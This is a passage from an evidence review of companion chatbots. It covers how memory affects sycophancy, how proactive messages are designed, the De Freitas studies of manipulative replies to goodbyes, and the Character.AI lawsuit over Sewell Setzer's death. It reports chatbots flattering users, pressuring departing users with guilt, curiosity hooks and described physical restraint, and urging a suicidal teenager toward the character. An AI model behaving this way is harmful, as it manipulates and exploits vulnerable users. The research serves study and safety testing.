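There is better evidence that memory changes what the chatbot writes. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then distilled each student's conversations into a memory profile. They gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged the writer of each dilemma to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

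| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In the first three models, a short profile increased flattery far more than the conversations it came from did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the profile's contents. If so, a company could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not become more sycophantic on this test when given a memory profile.

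Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 questions that called for an objective answer, each accompanied by memories of the user's beliefs or identity. The median model failed on about 97% of them, and failures fell substantially without the memories. The team used an automated search to find combinations that made models fail, so it is hard to accept its view that the questions fairly approximate real use. A question also counted as failed if any one of three replies was sycophantic, so a model whose replies each had an independent 69% chance of being sycophantic would fail 97% of the questions.

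The problem was hard to fix in the same experiments. Inserting only memories that closely matched the question cut the average failure rate from 88% to 14%, but the rate at which models failed to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Using a second model to choose the memories preserved most of their usefulness but left the flattery nearly unchanged.

### Carrying delusions between conversations

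OpenAI announced on 10 April 2025 that ChatGPT would draw on a user's past conversations. Dupré's *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* links that launch to the wave of delusions among chatbot users that followed. Plaintiffs have since made claims about memory in court. The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI also released its unusually flattering version of GPT-4o that month, so dates alone can't separate the two possible causes.

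Memory that stores a chatbot's replies could help sustain false beliefs by keeping the chatbot consistent with itself across conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how false beliefs pass back and forth between users and chatbots within conversations. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies sustained these beliefs more than any other influence, including its tendency to mirror or reinforce the user's beliefs.

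*DelusionEval* (2026) replays harmful conversations to newer models with varying amounts of the earlier exchange. According to the project's page at Stanford, GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when it received more of the history. GPT-4o behaved better in the replays than in the original conversations, and the researchers list the lack of memory across conversations as one of several possible reasons. They didn't test memory separately, so its contribution is an inference.

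Participants in Moore and colleagues' study averaged about 250 conversations each, and the median conversation was 14 messages long. Their delusions therefore lasted across many separate conversations, though the users themselves could have carried the beliefs from one to the next. When someone opens a new chat to check an idea, a model without memory has no record of having endorsed it, while a model with memory may already have the earlier endorsement in its prompt.

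## Messages the chatbot sends first

A proactive message is one that the chatbot or app sends when the user hasn't just written. It can bring the user back to the app, whereas memory has no effect until the user opens it. The message might be a reminder about an appointment, a question about an exam, or a note that the character was thinking about the user. Companies use proactive messages to draw people into another conversation, but there is almost no evidence on whether the messages make anyone dependent.

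### From trigger to delivery

A language model produces text only when other software calls it, so when a chatbot sends the first message, something other than a user's message must trigger it. The trigger can be a period of silence, a time of day, or an event saved in the app's memory, such as an exam. The software gives the model some context, usually recent conversation and stored notes, and requests a draft. A filter may then check the draft and the timing. If nothing blocks the message, the app delivers it in the chat or as a phone notification. A separate rule determines what happens if the user doesn't answer.

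Suppose the student in the invented example is spending the evening with a friend. By ten o'clock she hasn't written to the chatbot for twenty hours, so the app sends the model a note about her exam, and the model drafts a question about it. A quiet-hours rule might hold the message until morning. Without one, it arrives while she is still out, and even a kind message could pull her away from her friend.

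Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe each stage of how Lita, a companion they ran on the workplace messaging service Slack, sent messages first. Every three minutes, the software picked one of three starting points for each user: recent conversation, something in long-term memory, or one of Lita's "own" concerns. The model drafted a thought, and a separate call to a language model checked whether to send it. This check allowed only a clearly new topic, a reference to a specific past episode, or a first approach after at least ten minutes of silence. It blocked drafts that repeated a recent message or theme, came just after a conversation had closed, or came late at night without urgency. Its instructions were to block in cases of doubt. Lita also sent no further messages after three went unanswered.

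### Tasks and relationships as reasons

Assistants can also send messages first, often using the same mechanisms as companions. *A Life of Its Own*, the November 2026 study of companions that run on AI agents, examined the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, including four complete companions and four assistants. It didn't test the running software, and none of the projects was a commercial companion app. The assistants needed a useful task to justify a message, while for the companions the relationship could be the reason.

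The assistant GAIA acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tracked tasks, not for plans the user merely mentioned. Sentient, another assistant, uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth sending, given the timing and the user's priorities. The companion Miru can send a light greeting after a long silence or an unanswered message. According to its prompt, silence may signal restraint, and a long absence may signal coldness. N.E.K.O, also a companion, invites users to play small games.

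The researchers cite a principle from interface design that an interruption is justified only when its expected value outweighs its cost. Put simply, an app should send a message only if

*p* × *b* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the message helps, *b* is the benefit if it does, and *c* is the cost of interrupting. For a dental reminder, the benefit is fairly clear. For a message such as "thinking of you", the benefit is the contact itself, and an app that estimates it from replies will count a guilty reply as much as a glad one. The researchers also suggest that declining such a message may feel like rebuffing the companion. That is plausible, but reading code can't show how users feel.

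The projects also differ in what can stop a message. Sentient's code holds notifications during quiet hours, and N.E.K.O's code pauses contact after the user says goodbye. GAIA relies on a prompt instruction for the model to end a mistaken background run without notifying the user, but no code enforces this. The companion add-on dylan-heartbeat runs the model after a set period of silence and sends its output to the user's phone, unless the model outputs a specific marker for taking no action.

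These arrangements could look identical to a user, but an unwanted message would have a different cause in each. In Sentient, the developer's checks would have missed a situation; in GAIA, the model would have failed to follow its instructions; and in dylan-heartbeat, the system might have worked as designed. An investigator couldn't identify the cause from the text of the message alone.

The chatbots also differ in how they respond to refusals. If a user declines a game in N.E.K.O, the next invitation waits longer. The assistant Leon uses a model to judge whether a reply was a refusal, then makes similar suggestions less often. The model could mistake a reply such as "maybe later" for a refusal, or fail to recognize it as one. Miru adds the user's responses to earlier messages to its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows this record to the user.

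The same study includes interviews with ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described theirs as a romantic partner. One had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website without being asked. She knew about the timer but was still moved, because she thought that although "waking him up was programmed," he had chosen what to do. If other users feel the same way, telling them that a timer triggers the messages may do little to weaken the emotional effect. However, unlike most users, these women had chosen and built such features.

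### A month of messages from Lita

Ikeda and Ishikawa provide a rare count of how people respond to messages a chatbot sends first. Nine IT consultants at the researchers' company in Japan used the chatbot, Lita, for about 32 days in March and April 2026. The logs also include the first author's account, which started earlier. Lita's persona was a child in upper primary school who wrote one or two casual sentences at a time.

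People answered 96 of Lita's 428 proactive messages (22.4%) within an hour. They answered 72.6% of Lita's replies to their own messages in the same time. Most of this gap is probably due to timing, since a person who has just written to Lita is already in the chat, while a proactive message may arrive during a meeting. Response rates varied between people from 2.6% to 34.7%.

The brake blocked more than 99% of the drafts, most often because they repeated a recent theme. The researchers also counted drafts by starting point, using a separate log whose totals differ slightly from those above:

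| Starting point | Drafts | Sent | Answered within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent conversation | 22,607 | 172 | 40 |
| Lita's "own" concerns | 13,948 | 146 | 30 |
| A stored memory | 19,734 | 123 | 22 |

People answered 18% of the messages based on a stored memory, compared with 23% of those that continued a recent conversation. With so few answers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

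Participants liked Lita starting conversations more than their response rate suggests. Six of the nine named this as one of the best parts of the experience, and only one named Lita's memory. Two complained that it kept raising the same topics, and one of them said this made replying feel like a chore. A company might conclude that the feature was failing if it looked only at replies, but would probably keep it if it looked only at satisfaction.

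The deployment provides very little evidence about dependence. When participants were asked whether they would miss talking to Lita, their answers averaged only 24% of the way up the scale. People who found Lita more proactive reported a stronger personal connection with it (a correlation of 0.92), but only nine people took part and they answered both sets of questions at the same time, so the correlation can't show that the messages created the connection. The participants were the researchers' colleagues, and seven of the nine usually spent less than five minutes per session. Nobody used a version of Lita that only replied, so the study can't show how many of the 96 answers led to conversations that wouldn't have happened anyway.

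### Commercial rules

Meta's reported rules for unprompted messages are the most specific for a commercial product. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on guidelines for a project called Omni, in which the data-labelling firm Alignerr helped to train Meta's customisable characters to send follow-up messages. According to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the guidelines stated that the project would provide value for users and help to "improve re-engagement and user retention". If the account is accurate, this is direct evidence that the messages were partly intended to keep people using the product. In one sample message, a film-themed character asked whether the user had discovered any new soundtracks and offered recommendations for a movie night.

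SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a Meta character could send a user only one unprompted message, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days. heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* instead gives the threshold as five questions within 14 days of starting a conversation, and reports that Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing the feature. A Meta spokesperson said that a character would not send a second message if the user ignored the first. The messages also had to stay positive, fit the character and the earlier conversation, and avoid sensitive topics unless the user had raised them.

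These limits would prevent much of the pestering, but they do less for someone who is becoming dependent. The chatbot stops writing to a person who ignores one message, but if answering makes the user eligible for another, someone who always answers could keep receiving them. The exception for sensitive topics also matters more with a companion, because people confide in companions. It would let a character write first about the student's father, since she had mentioned him.

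It's unclear whether the follow-ups went beyond a test. Meta has since restricted its characters in other ways. It paused teenagers' access to them worldwide in January 2026, according to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026). In August 2026, it stopped letting people create or edit characters through AI Studio, its character-building service, according to a note added to the service's launch announcement (Meta, 2024). Existing characters and chats remain active.

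Replika presents proactive messages as a benefit. According to Replika's *How do I set up my app's notifications*, users who turn notifications on receive messages "throughout the day", including check-ins and follow-ups to earlier conversations. The help page doesn't give a daily limit or explain what happens when a user stops answering. In its App Store listing, Replika advertises "proactive check-ins" as part of its biggest update since 2017 and invites users to connect other apps so that the companion can "show up at the right moments". It also offers nudges to reconnect with a friend or take a walk. These could reduce a user's reliance on the app if the user follows the suggestion instead of staying to talk about it.

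Replika at least lets users control its notifications. Linky and Paradot reward users for turning notifications on, so users who do may not actually want to hear from a character. Comparable rules for Character.AI are hard to find. The content of notifications matters as well as their number, since participants in a diary study reported notifications that expressed jealousy. Legislators have begun to limit messages meant to bring users back.

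### No test of dependence so far

No experiment appears to have varied whether a companion chatbot messages users first and then measured their dependence, though a small or recent one may exist. Trials of other features can't show the effect of these messages, partly because they required participants to use the chatbot regularly. Guingrich and Graziano's participants, for example, had already agreed to return every day, so a notification could do little to bring them back.

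Research on ordinary app notifications can help with part of the problem. Experiments that randomly vary alerts can show whether they bring people back, which times work best, and how many it takes before people turn them off. The same methods would work for a companion app. People may also have mixed feelings about being approached. Ikeda and Ishikawa cite a study in which voice assistant users wanted the assistant to take the initiative but also found this intrusive.

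Findings about dependence are much harder to transfer to companion apps. A companion's message comes from a character the user may love, so ignoring it may feel unkind, which is unlikely with a shopping app's alert. A text from a friend is closer in tone, but a friend has limited time and sometimes needs help in return. A companion app can send affectionate messages to millions of people at almost no cost, each when the person is most likely to answer.

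A good trial would separate the effect of a reminder from the effect of its emotional content. Researchers could randomly assign new adult users of a companion app, with their consent, to three groups. The first would get no proactive messages, the second would get plain notices that their conversation was available, and the third would get messages in the character's voice, such as "I missed you." Both kinds of message would arrive on the same schedule. Participants could use the app freely and turn the messages off at any time.

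The researchers would mainly measure emotional dependence, using a questionnaire repeated for at least six months. They would also measure sleep and time spent with friends. They would compare people by the group they were assigned to, even if they had turned the messages off. A study of rare, serious dependence needs roughly 2,300 people per group, and a trial of that size would also usually detect an average difference between groups of about 0.08 standard deviations.

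A company might prefer to randomise individual messages, so that each person receives some and not others. This would show, at little expense, whether a message brings someone back that evening. It would be a poor test of dependence, because dependence builds up over time and every user would have a mixture of sent and withheld messages.

If both kinds of message increased dependence by about the same amount, the contact itself would be the likely cause, and limiting how often the chatbot sends messages would be a sensible remedy. If only the character's messages increased dependence, companies could keep the reminders and remove the claims of missing the user. If neither did, that would be good evidence against a large average effect in new users, but the effect on people who had already spent a year with a companion would need a separate trial.

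## Manipulative replies to goodbyes

A conversation with a chatbot has no natural end, because the chatbot never has to leave. Knox and colleagues list this among the traits that could make a companion harmful. The user has to end the conversation, and some users say goodbye first, as they would to a person. A manipulative farewell is a reply to that goodbye which uses guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user talking. In experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation for up to about a minute longer on average. No experiment appears to have tested whether they make anyone dependent.

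Nearly all the numbers come from a working paper that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues released in August 2025. It doesn't seem to have been published in a journal yet. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announced a talk by De Freitas that August, includes a revised abstract but lists no journal, and Chen and Hiniker still cited the preprint in September.

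### How often people say goodbye

De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that a goodbye gives the app "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave". That signal is useful to a company that makes money from people using its app, because the chatbot can reply before the user leaves, which it can't do when someone just puts the phone down.

De Freitas and colleagues searched three collections of conversations for 60 ways of saying goodbye, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from their own earlier experiment on loneliness. None of these collections came from the large commercial companion apps, where the rate may differ.

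Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. Some of that increase may occur only because a longer conversation has more messages in which one of the 60 expressions can appear. But if the increase is real, the heaviest users give an app the most chances to respond to a goodbye.

### An audit of six apps

To find out how apps respond to goodbyes, the researchers audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. In each test, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the next reply. They ran 200 tests on each app, each with a new account or a fresh conversation. The 1,200 replies came from the real apps, but they were responses to a simulated user rather than a person trying to leave.

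Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The examples below follow those in the Harvard Gazette.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | The chatbot begs the user not to go because it needs them | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
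| Fear of missing out | The chatbot offers to show a selfie it took that day | 15.5% |
| Coercive restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. In the invented case of the student, the character's reply about sitting alone in the dark would count as emotional neglect.

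Across the five apps other than Flourish, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish's replies used none, and including it would lower the average to 31.2%. The two readers agreed almost perfectly on every app.

Agreement between two colleagues doesn't settle what should count as manipulation, though. The researchers had told GPT-4o to chat for four messages, ask questions throughout and then say it was leaving, and "You're leaving already?" is a fairly natural reply to someone who does that. But if the whole premature-exit category were dropped, about a quarter of the replies on the five apps would still contain some other tactic. Fifty of the thousand replies used coercive restraint.

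The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so De Freitas and colleagues argue that they are part of the apps' default behaviour and don't depend on a long relationship. That seems right, but it leaves open what happens to someone who has used an app for a year, when the chatbot has stored memories to draw on and perhaps a history of being told to stop. As a very rough estimate, if goodbyes were as common on these apps as in the three collections, a person who had one conversation a day would get a manipulative reply to a goodbye every two or three weeks.

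### Why Flourish was different

Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose alongside profit. Unlike the other five apps, it sold no premium add-ons at the time of the audit. The researchers had predicted that it would not manipulate people who said goodbye, and they found no cases in 200 attempts. The true rate is therefore probably below 1.5%, at least for short conversations like these.

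Flourish is good evidence that a company can build a companion chatbot that doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye. It is weaker evidence about why the other five apps do, because it is only one app and differs from them in purpose, personality and audience as well as in how it makes money.

Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five apps, even though its 2023 reward model discouraged clean goodbyes. This doesn't fit easily with the obvious explanation that tuning chatbots harder for engagement makes them more manipulative. Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, and the researchers reached it through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app.

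De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the high rates there may come from possessive characters that users wrote and enjoy. They leave the question of how the behaviour got into the apps to future research.

### The experiment

In May 2025 the team tested five of the six tactics, leaving out ignoring the goodbye, though the Harvard Gazette reported that all six had worked. The analysis covers 1,161 online participants, who each received $3 to talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and imitated the style of companion apps. A pop-up then told them to choose one of three farewells to send. Jessie's reply depended on each participant's randomly assigned group. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

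| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Coercive restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

Every tactic beat the neutral goodbye on all three measures, and each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fear-of-missing-out reply was the strongest by a clear margin. It works by arousing curiosity, with Jessie saying there is one more thing to say before the user leaves.

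The best-known result of this research is that manipulative farewells raise engagement "up to 14×". That figure is for messages only, and only for the curiosity hook. It is also an increase over the neutral group, not a ratio between the groups:

(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7.

People who received the hook sent nearly 16 times as many messages as the neutral group, stayed about 6 times as long and wrote 7 times as many words. The message ratio is so large mainly because hardly anyone answered the neutral goodbye. If the neutral group had sent half a message each on average, the ratio would have been about 7, even though the hook would still have added nearly as many messages. The absolute differences, 3.4 messages and 82 seconds, are more informative.

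Putting the "14×" next to the audit's 37.4%, as news coverage tends to do, is also misleading because the curiosity hook appeared in only about 6% of replies on the five apps. Weighting the experiment's results by how often each of the five tactics appeared in the audit gives a stay of about 56 seconds and 1.5 messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.23 messages for a neutral goodbye. A typical manipulative reply therefore keeps the user in the chat perhaps 40 seconds longer than a neutral one.

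A more basic problem is that the experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving the conversation open. The neutral reply closed the conversation by telling people to take care and wishing them a peaceful day. The curiosity hook promised something that people could only hear by writing back, and other replies contained a question or a protest that called for an answer. An innocent question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, would presumably also have drawn more messages than the neutral reply, but no group received one. The curiosity hook's effect is probably too large to be explained entirely by leaving the conversation open, but this could explain a good part of the effect of the weaker tactics.

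### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the conversation, participants rated the curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they had felt just after Jessie's reply. The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether a tactic changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer.

Curiosity helped explain the hook's effect on all three measures of engagement (time, messages and words). For every tactic, anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a complaint and then leaving. The needy reply seems to have made people less curious, which reduced its effect on engagement. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

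De Freitas and colleagues doubted that people would feel much guilt towards a chatbot they had known for only 15 minutes, and found that they didn't. This result is a poor test of De Freitas's later theory that simulated need draws on people's urge to give care, because that urge should be strongest in people who already love their companion.

Participants' messages are more revealing than the scales. The team read 250 of the conversations in which a participant had answered Jessie's manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, 31% continued out of curiosity and 15% reacted negatively, with some overlap. Everyone who answered the curiosity hook showed curiosity. A third of those who answered the restraint message objected to it, and one asked whether Jessie was threatening them. Others reassured the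 chatbot or offered to come back at eight that evening.

Much of the extra engagement therefore consisted of people trying to leave a second time. The 75.4% applies only to people who wrote back. A reply such as "I said I'm going" would count as a success for a company that measured engagement by counting messages, and also under a reward model like Chai's.

The study did not include a scale for politeness, which may be its most important omission. People in ordinary conversation seldom walk away while someone is speaking to them. In a follow-up experiment with the same hook, the curiosity ratings accounted for only 6 or 7 seconds of extra time and about 0.3 extra messages, a small fraction of what the hook had added in the first experiment. Either the scale measured curiosity badly or people stayed mostly for some other reason.

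### Longer conversations and costs to the company

That follow-up, in June 2025, used 1,160 people from a sample matched to the US population. It compared the curiosity hook with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The hook worked again, and it worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15. Curiosity ratings were about 68 out of 100 with the hook and 51 without it, while enjoyment was about 57 either way. This direct comparison of randomly assigned groups is the strongest evidence that the hook doesn't work by making the conversation more pleasant.

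De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel immune, since five minutes is enough. The experiment supports this for replies that provoke curiosity. It doesn't show that the length of a relationship is irrelevant, because the longer conversations added only ten minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the team didn't repeat the test with replies that provoke guilt.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app, whether they would warn others, and whether the company deserved a lawsuit.

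| Reply to the goodbye | Would stop using the app | Would warn others | Deserves a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.6 | 35.5 | 16.6 |
| Coercive restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 | 37.4 |
| Emotional neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 | 31.0 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 | 20.5 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 | 16.2 |
| Fear of missing out | 43.0 | 35.6 | 17.2 |

Replies that tried to restrain the user or sounded needy put people off on every measure. The curiosity hook, which had kept people longest, did the imaginary company no detectable harm. A company that tested these replies against each other and tracked both engagement and complaints would probably choose the hook.

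De Freitas told Karpas for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. Participants in his own study did a little better than that, rating all five tactics, including the hook, as clearly more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the hook but not minded it much. The HBS AI Institute abstract reports that perceiving manipulative intent suppresses the engagement that comes from curiosity, so pointing the tactic out to users might weaken its effect.

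These readers were imagining an app they had never used. Attached users may react quite differently to the same words, and people who intend to quit may not do so.

### From seconds to dependence

These experiments fall far short of showing that manipulative farewells make people dependent. They measured only what happened in the ten minutes after one goodbye, in one paid session, with a chatbot the participants had not chosen. Participants said goodbye in response to a pop-up instruction. Probably few of them missed the chatbot, Jessie, the next day, though nobody measured this.

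Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Someone who hears a plea every night could learn that leaving hurts the companion and that staying relieves the guilt, and over months that might become the kind of need the dependence questionnaires describe. But clinginess might drive away people who would otherwise have grown attached, as the ratings in the last experiment suggest. Both could happen in the same app. It would then lose casual users while its most attached users grew more attached, so average engagement among those who remained would look excellent.

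Forty seconds is also an average, and most of the harm may occur in cases far from it. Many people left almost at once, a few stayed for minutes, and the ten-minute limit cut off anyone who might have talked late into the night. A company whose system prompt produces these replies could test for lasting harm by changing a few lines of the prompt for a random half of its long-term users.

### People who tried to leave

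The interview study by Chen and Hiniker is the best source on what these replies do within a real relationship. Thirteen of its sixteen participants also reviewed their chat histories and shared screenshots of particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. Six had their relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. Her farewell conversation with the chatbot made her "second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. When she logged in again several years later for the study, the chatbot told her it had missed her. Her case is the closest in the literature to a manipulative farewell influencing a real decision to quit, though she did end the relationship.

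Appeals made as a user is leaving are only one of the things that make a companion chatbot hard to leave. One participant, who hadn't said goodbye, told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and got a reply about whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant wanted to leave the app Kindroid but kept going back, which he attributed to its lifelike moving avatars, not its messages.

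The suicide threat in this study came from a Character.AI chatbot that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book the participant had not read. The threat frightened her so much that she became wary of trying another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endlessly coaxing them to continue, soliciting care, validating them excessively, and gaslighting. The paper draws on interviews and chat excerpts from people in AI relationships, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and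 young adults, and a researcher's conversations with Character.AI characters.

Most manipulative farewells fall under coaxing or soliciting care. In one example, a user worried about a nine o'clock curfew, and the romantic companion replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt. General assistants showed a milder pattern throughout conversations, in which they praised the question, answered it and then offered something more, such as further ways to cook potatoes. This pattern could prolong a conversation, but De Freitas's team would not have counted these replies because they come before the user says goodbye.

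The term is useful because it covers tactics that work through affection, which older lists of dark patterns mostly missed. The weak point in its definition is the clause about the product's interests. Some patterns have direct testimony behind them, such as a participant's report that arguments with her companion used up her free messages, after which she had to pay. For others, Hiniker and colleagues describe how a company could make money from the pattern but don't show that any company does. A threat that scares a user away from AI relationships is hard to describe as serving the product, however harmful it is.

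Chen and Hiniker acknowledge their study's limits. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and all participants chose which parts of their chats to share. People with dull or painless relationships had less reason to volunteer. The study therefore shows that these replies occur and how some users experience them, but it can't establish how often they occur or compare these users with similar people whose companions don't reply this way.

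### Testing whether a chatbot lets people go

As a remedy, Chen and Hiniker suggest that companions should accept the end of a relationship gracefully. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* makes a similar recommendation for teenagers' companions, which would rule out jealousy, neediness or distress when a user disengages.

Newer safety tests have begun to check for manipulative replies to goodbyes. *CompanionSafe* (2026) includes conversations in which the user wants to leave. In one published example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave the user a receipt they had asked for and did nothing to stop them from leaving, and the test's automated judge marked the conversation safe. A failure rate can't be estimated from one example, but it shows that a developer can run such a check before release.

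*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has a much broader rubric. Its category of engagement hooks includes cliffhangers, guilt over a user's absence, "I'm always here for you", and any invitation to return that isn't tied to a concrete task, so "come back anytime" fails. That is probably too strict for a shop assistant but may be about right for a companion whose user is trying to cut down. Because its rubric is broader, a failure rate from *EUDAIMONIA* would not be comparable with the audit's 37.4%. The neutral goodbye in De Freitas's experiment, which told people to take care and have a peaceful day, would pass under either definition.

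## Lawsuits and laws that name design features

Lawsuits cover serious harms that experiments on goodbyes, which last only a few minutes, are too short to capture. Plaintiffs have to explain what was wrong with the product, and in several recent suits they blame design features as well as particular messages. Their filings contain some of the most detailed accounts of how a feature might contribute to a death or a breakdown, but most of these accounts are one side's allegations. No companion chatbot case appears to have reached a verdict, so no court has decided, after hearing the evidence, that a feature caused an injury.

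### The death of Sewell Setzer

The main court account of Sewell Setzer's death is in *Order* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided whether a lawsuit by his mother, Megan Garcia, could go ahead. At that stage a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so the account is Garcia's, and nobody has tested it at trial.

Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, at fourteen. He talked to characters that posed as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of those conversations were romantic or sexual. One character, Daenerys, asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain other women's interest. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he couldn't go a day without the character and that both of them became depressed when they were apart. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, quit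 a school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and attributed his problems to social media.

In February 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and wrote to the Daenerys chatbot about coming home to it. The chatbot's reply urged him to come, and he died by suicide moments later.

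If Garcia's account is right, the journal entry clearly describes emotional dependence, but it can't show which part of the product, if any, caused that dependence.

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the researcher Julian De Freitas); and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders. She objected to what the characters had written about sex and suicide and to how the company had built the app. She said it didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and didn't let them exclude indecent content. She also objected to the characters' human mannerisms. She said they stuttered, used fillers such as "Uhm", showed the moving dots of someone typing, and often insisted that they were real people.

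Among the judge's examples of design complaints, only the mannerisms belong to the four main features covered here, as a form of relationship-seeking behaviour. The others concern missing safeguards. *Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against such products, calls humanlike design the app's most prominent feature and notes that the company advertised "AI that feels alive". The judge's examples don't include memory, but Garcia (2025) objected in Senate testimony to memory that captures a psychiatric profile of children.

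### Defects in the app and ideas within it

Many of Garcia's claims relied on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers responsible for defective products. She sought strict liability, under which a plaintiff doesn't have to prove negligence or bad intent. US courts mostly use two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, which courts often judge by comparing it with a safer design the maker could have used. The second test resembles Knox and colleagues' comparison between a companion and a more responsibly designed one. Flourish, which let simulated users leave without pressure, could help show that a safer design was practical.

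Some lawyers think strict liability is a poor fit for AI. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John O. McGinnis, who argues that courts can't know enough to weigh all the consequences and might discourage systems that do more good than harm. This worry has some force for companion chatbots, because court records don't show the times a chatbot relieved someone's loneliness for an evening. It is weaker when a suit targets a single feature, since a company can often remove that feature and keep most of the benefit.

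Character Technologies replied that its app was a service, not a product. The judge noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they have refused to hold game makers strictly liable for the ideas in violent games. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product after someone hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. The judge applied the same distinction to Character.AI, treating it as a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not where they arise from ideas or expression within it. The judge added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

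The distinction between design and expression is easier to apply to a missing age check, which contains no words, than to a chatbot's manner. "Uhm" is a word, but a company's decision to make its characters hesitate like people is a design choice. The judge listed the mannerisms with the design complaints and didn't explain why they weren't expression. In the invented case of the student, the hidden instruction to show sadness whenever a user leaves would probably count as design, while the sentence about sitting alone in the dark looks like expression. Her lawyer would have a much stronger product claim with the instruction than with the chat log alone.

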